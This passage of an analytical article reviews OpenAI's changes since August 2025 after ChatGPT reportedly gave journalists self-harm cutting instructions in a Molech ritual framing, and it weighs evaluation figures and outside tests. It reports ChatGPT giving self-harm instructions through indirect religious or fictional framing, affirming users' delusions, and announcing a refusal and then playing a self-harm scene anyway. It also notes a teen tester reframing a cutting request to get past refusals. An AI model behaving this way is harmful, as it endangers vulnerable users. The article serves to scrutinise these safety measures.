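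The other passage describes a person who enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock because they realised they were invincible after two nights without sleep. OpenAI wrote that the model might not recognise the danger or might "infer play", and could reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. Like the imagined worshipper of Molech, this driver is excited, asks for no help with self-harm and could easily get hurt. The passage is the closest OpenAI came in August to describing what had happened in Shroff's chats, and the failure it describes does not depend on the length of the conversation.

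## What OpenAI changed and what tests have found since August 2025

No public evidence links any of OpenAI's later changes to The Atlantic's report, though some of them could have prevented answers like the ones Shroff and her colleagues got. Most of the changes take effect only when ChatGPT detects that a user is in distress or means harm, and the Molech testers seemed curious.

### Safe completions

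In August 2025, two weeks after the article, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained with a method called safe completion. This is the change most relevant to the Molech chats, though it came too soon to be a reaction to the article. Earlier models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this earlier training can be brittle when the user's intention is unclear.

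Safe-completion training focuses on the model's answer instead. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes penalizing answers that break a safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious breaches, and rewarding answers within policy for being helpful. A refusal can also earn this reward if it is informative and offers a safe alternative. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the exact electrical set-up to ignite a firework. The older o3 treated the request as benign and calculated the figures. GPT-5 withheld them, pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

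A model trained this way could explain Leviticus and write an invocation but leave out instructions for cutting, whether the user seemed to be a scholar, a novelist or a believer. That would have been the right answer to Shroff. But the training works only if the scoring system detects cutting instructions in ritual language, and OpenAI presents the method mainly as a solution for biology and cybersecurity.

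OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model scored 0.805 for self-harm instructions, meaning that an automated grader found disallowed content in about one in five answers. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models were getting wrong, so ordinary users would have met such answers far less often.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had tested GPT-4o that summer, concluded that GPT-5 was worse. Its researchers sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 gave significantly more harmful answers and that the group blamed safe completion.

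The first finding is easier to accept than the second. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much more than safety training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one method. The group also published on 14 October, eleven days after OpenAI had updated the default model, and may well have tested the older version. Still, the retest is a reason not to assume that the method made ChatGPT safer in practice, even if it suits indirect requests in theory.

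### Break reminders, routing and a new line in the Model Spec

The break reminders OpenAI introduced in August are based on how long someone has been using ChatGPT. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the idea came from a study of heavy users published in March, but the company did not adopt it until months later. Some staff thought the study was too small.

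Such a reminder would almost certainly not have appeared in Shroff's short exchange. Testers at Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, sent nearly 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT's version for teenagers in 2026 and saw two reminders, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats.

By September 2025, ChatGPT had a router, a program that decides whether a fast chat model or a slower reasoning model should answer. That month, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI was using this routing by October, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

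Routing the Molech chats to a reasoning model might have helped. In its November 2025 safety report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI scored the reasoning version of GPT-5 at 0.979 for avoiding self-harm instructions and the August chat version at 0.858. But Shroff showed no acute distress, so the router probably would not have switched her to a reasoning model.

OpenAI's October 2025 revision of the Model Spec is more relevant to The Atlantic's report. It added that models should "pay closer attention to indirect signals" of possible self-harm or suicide risk, and should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress. Both provisions could apply to a tester who spoke of giving blood to a god.

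Both provisions still fit this case only loosely, because they concern a person who may be unwell, and someone can want to make a blood offering out of conviction or for a dare. The existing rule against enabling self-harm already covered Shroff's question about where to draw the blood, so the problem was more ChatGPT's failure to apply that rule in an unfamiliar setting than the lack of a new one.

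### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports several tests of an update to GPT-5 that went live on 3 October. In one, psychiatrists and psychologists from the company's network compared different models' answers in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o (n = 630).

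This is the most relevant comparison for the Molech case, since Shroff probably used GPT-4o. But OpenAI did not publish the two rates behind the 52 per cent. The clinicians also reached the same verdict on an answer only 71 to 77 per cent of the time across the topics they judged, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin flips. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* noted that disagreement and expressed hope for updated data within a year.

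A second test used an automated grader on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91 per cent of them, against 77 per cent for the August version, so failures fell from 23 to 9 per cent, a drop of about three-fifths. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to go wrong, so 9 per cent is not the failure rate in everyday use.

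OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in long conversations. It tested them on a new set of cases it had built, modelled on real situations, in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. This is a good result on a direct test of the weakness OpenAI admitted in August. But nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that any of the users arrived at the request through religion or history.

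OpenAI also estimated that the rate of unsatisfactory answers about self-harm in real use had fallen by 65 per cent. The estimate depends on finding the relevant conversations, which OpenAI calls an "ongoing area of research". If its detection system mistook chats about Molech for discussions of religion, they would be missing from the figures both before and after the update.

Scores for the same model versions also differ between OpenAI's documents. In the October addendum, the update raised the default model's score for self-harm instructions from 0.805 to 0.890. In the GPT-5.1 report a few weeks later, the same two versions scored 0.858 and 0.943, a gain of the same size. For self-harm intent, the addendum shows a rise from 0.874 to 0.933, while the later report puts both versions at 0.893. OpenAI had warned that its evaluations might change over time, and the test set or the grading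 probably changed between the two documents.

GPT-5.1 did not clearly improve on this measure. Its chat and reasoning versions both scored 0.950 for self-harm instructions, which was a slight rise for the chat version but a drop from 0.979 for the reasoning version. OpenAI also noted that the reasoning version did worse than its predecessor on self-harm prompts that included images. By May 2026, ChatGPT's default was GPT-5.5 Instant, so most users were no longer using the models that received these scores.

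### Risk that emerges over time

In October 2025 Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, told Platformer that ChatGPT might respond better if it could draw on past conversations. Seven months later, OpenAI announced a similar approach in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes two changes.

The first is training ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages in a single conversation change the meaning of a later one, so that it may refuse a request that looks ordinary alone. This is closer to Shroff's case than anything else OpenAI has announced. However, OpenAI describes the earlier messages as containing "signs of distress or possible harmful intent". A wish to make a blood offering might count as harmful intent, but OpenAI gives no example that shows whether it does.

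The second change, safety summaries, carries a warning from one conversation to another. It works in three steps:

1. A separate model, trained to reason about safety, writes a short factual note when a conversation contains signs of serious risk.
2. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time, apart from its general memory of the user.
3. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern to which the note is relevant, ChatGPT can draw on it and de-escalate, withhold details or suggest something safer.

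If a user talks on Monday about wanting to die and asks a bland question about medicines on Wednesday, the second chat looks harmless without a note about the first. A note could also help in a Molech case if someone planned a rite one day and came back the next to ask about the cutting. But the first chat would have to look dangerous enough to produce a note, and there would be none if ChatGPT treated it as a lesson in ancient religion.

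OpenAI tested both changes on conversations that imitated high-risk situations. Safe responses in long self-harm and suicide conversations "improved by 50%". Across separate conversations, they improved by 39 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant. Graders rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with the summaries and those written without them.

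OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from the improvement alone. The numbers below are invented. In each row, the share of safe answers rises by half.

| Safe answers before (invented) | Safe answers after (invented) | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% |

If OpenAI meant that the share of safe answers grew by half, that share must have started at two-thirds or lower, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. The earlier system would then have failed at least a third of these long test conversations. If OpenAI meant a rise of 50 percentage points, the earlier system failed at least half.

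Either reading is hard to reconcile with the 95 per cent reliability of October 2025, because a share of safe answers that high could rise by only about a twentieth. The May tests must therefore have used harder conversations or a stricter standard. Making tests harder is a sensible way to keep finding faults, but it means nobody can measure progress by comparing the two results.

### What outside testers found

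The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on the study of heavy users found the newer model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, published by Common Sense Media on 14 November 2025, was less favorable. Common Sense Media's researchers and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab posed as teenagers with 13 mental health conditions to test GPT-5 in ChatGPT and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

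All four had improved at answering explicit statements about suicide and self-harm in a single message. In long conversations their performance "degraded dramatically", and they missed warning signs that the testers had spread over several messages. When a tester in one long chat described an imagined relationship with a celebrity and mentioned hearing voices, ChatGPT treated it as relationship trouble. As in the Molech chats, it responded to the stated topic and missed the risk that the details together suggested.

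These results are compatible with OpenAI's 95 per cent figure, which came from testing whether the model kept refusing to give self-harm instructions. Common Sense Media tested whether chatbots recognised illness from scattered hints, which is harder to do and takes more judgement to mark.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. They rated the product an "unacceptable risk", but found that it generally did not provide self-harm methods, which is the result most relevant to the Molech case.

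One of the test characters, a 13-year-old, asked outright for help with cutting. After ChatGPT redirected her, she presented the request as a school project and then as a question about cooking. These attempts are the closest these tests came to an indirect request for cutting instructions. But ChatGPT had every reason to be suspicious of them because she had already asked openly, whereas Shroff began with a harmless subject.

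Role-play exposed a weakness that direct questions did not. When testers proposed a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT said it wouldn't play the scene, then started it in the next sentence. It gave no instructions in that exchange, but a fictional request could still get the model to break a limit it had just stated.

The failing grade came mostly from missed referrals. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource. On suicide and self-harm, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 88 per cent before the launch to 77 per cent after it, while the share that offered any resource stayed at 88 per cent. The group's threshold was 95 per cent. In these answers, ChatGPT also nearly stopped asking questions, including useful ones about whether the teenager was safe. It still offered to continue, much as it had offered the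 Molech testers another rite.

The tests before and after the launch took place weeks apart, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between, so the new teenage settings may not have caused the decline. Common Sense Media also did not calculate how closely its raters agreed. OpenAI disputed the method and said the tests did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute behind the assessment gets some of its funding from industry, including makers of products it evaluates.

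Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Molech conversations on GPT-5 or any later model.

### People who read the chats

Human reviewers could in principle catch what the automated safeguards miss, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Even a larger team would see a chat like Shroff's only after ChatGPT had answered, and only if something had flagged it.

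*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that other people read users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. They might come across a blood ritual, but their purpose is to improve training data, not to help the user.

Users can also report an answer themselves. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin reported harmful answers through OpenAI's form for the European Union. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of their 20 reports.

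### The Madison lawsuit

A lawsuit filed in California in June 2026 also concerns ChatGPT and religion. The family of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama who died in June 2025, alleges that GPT-4o fed her grandiose religious delusions and encouraged her suicide. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported the allegations in July 2026 in *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic*. OpenAI did not reply to the reporter's request for comment.

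According to the complaint, Madison began using ChatGPT for emails and expenses in December 2024, and her relationship with it deepened over the following months. The suit probably involves the same model as the Molech chats, and in both cases ChatGPT reportedly used religious language to encourage someone. But a family's allegations about one woman's months of use don't show why ChatGPT gave three journalists cutting instructions within a short conversation.
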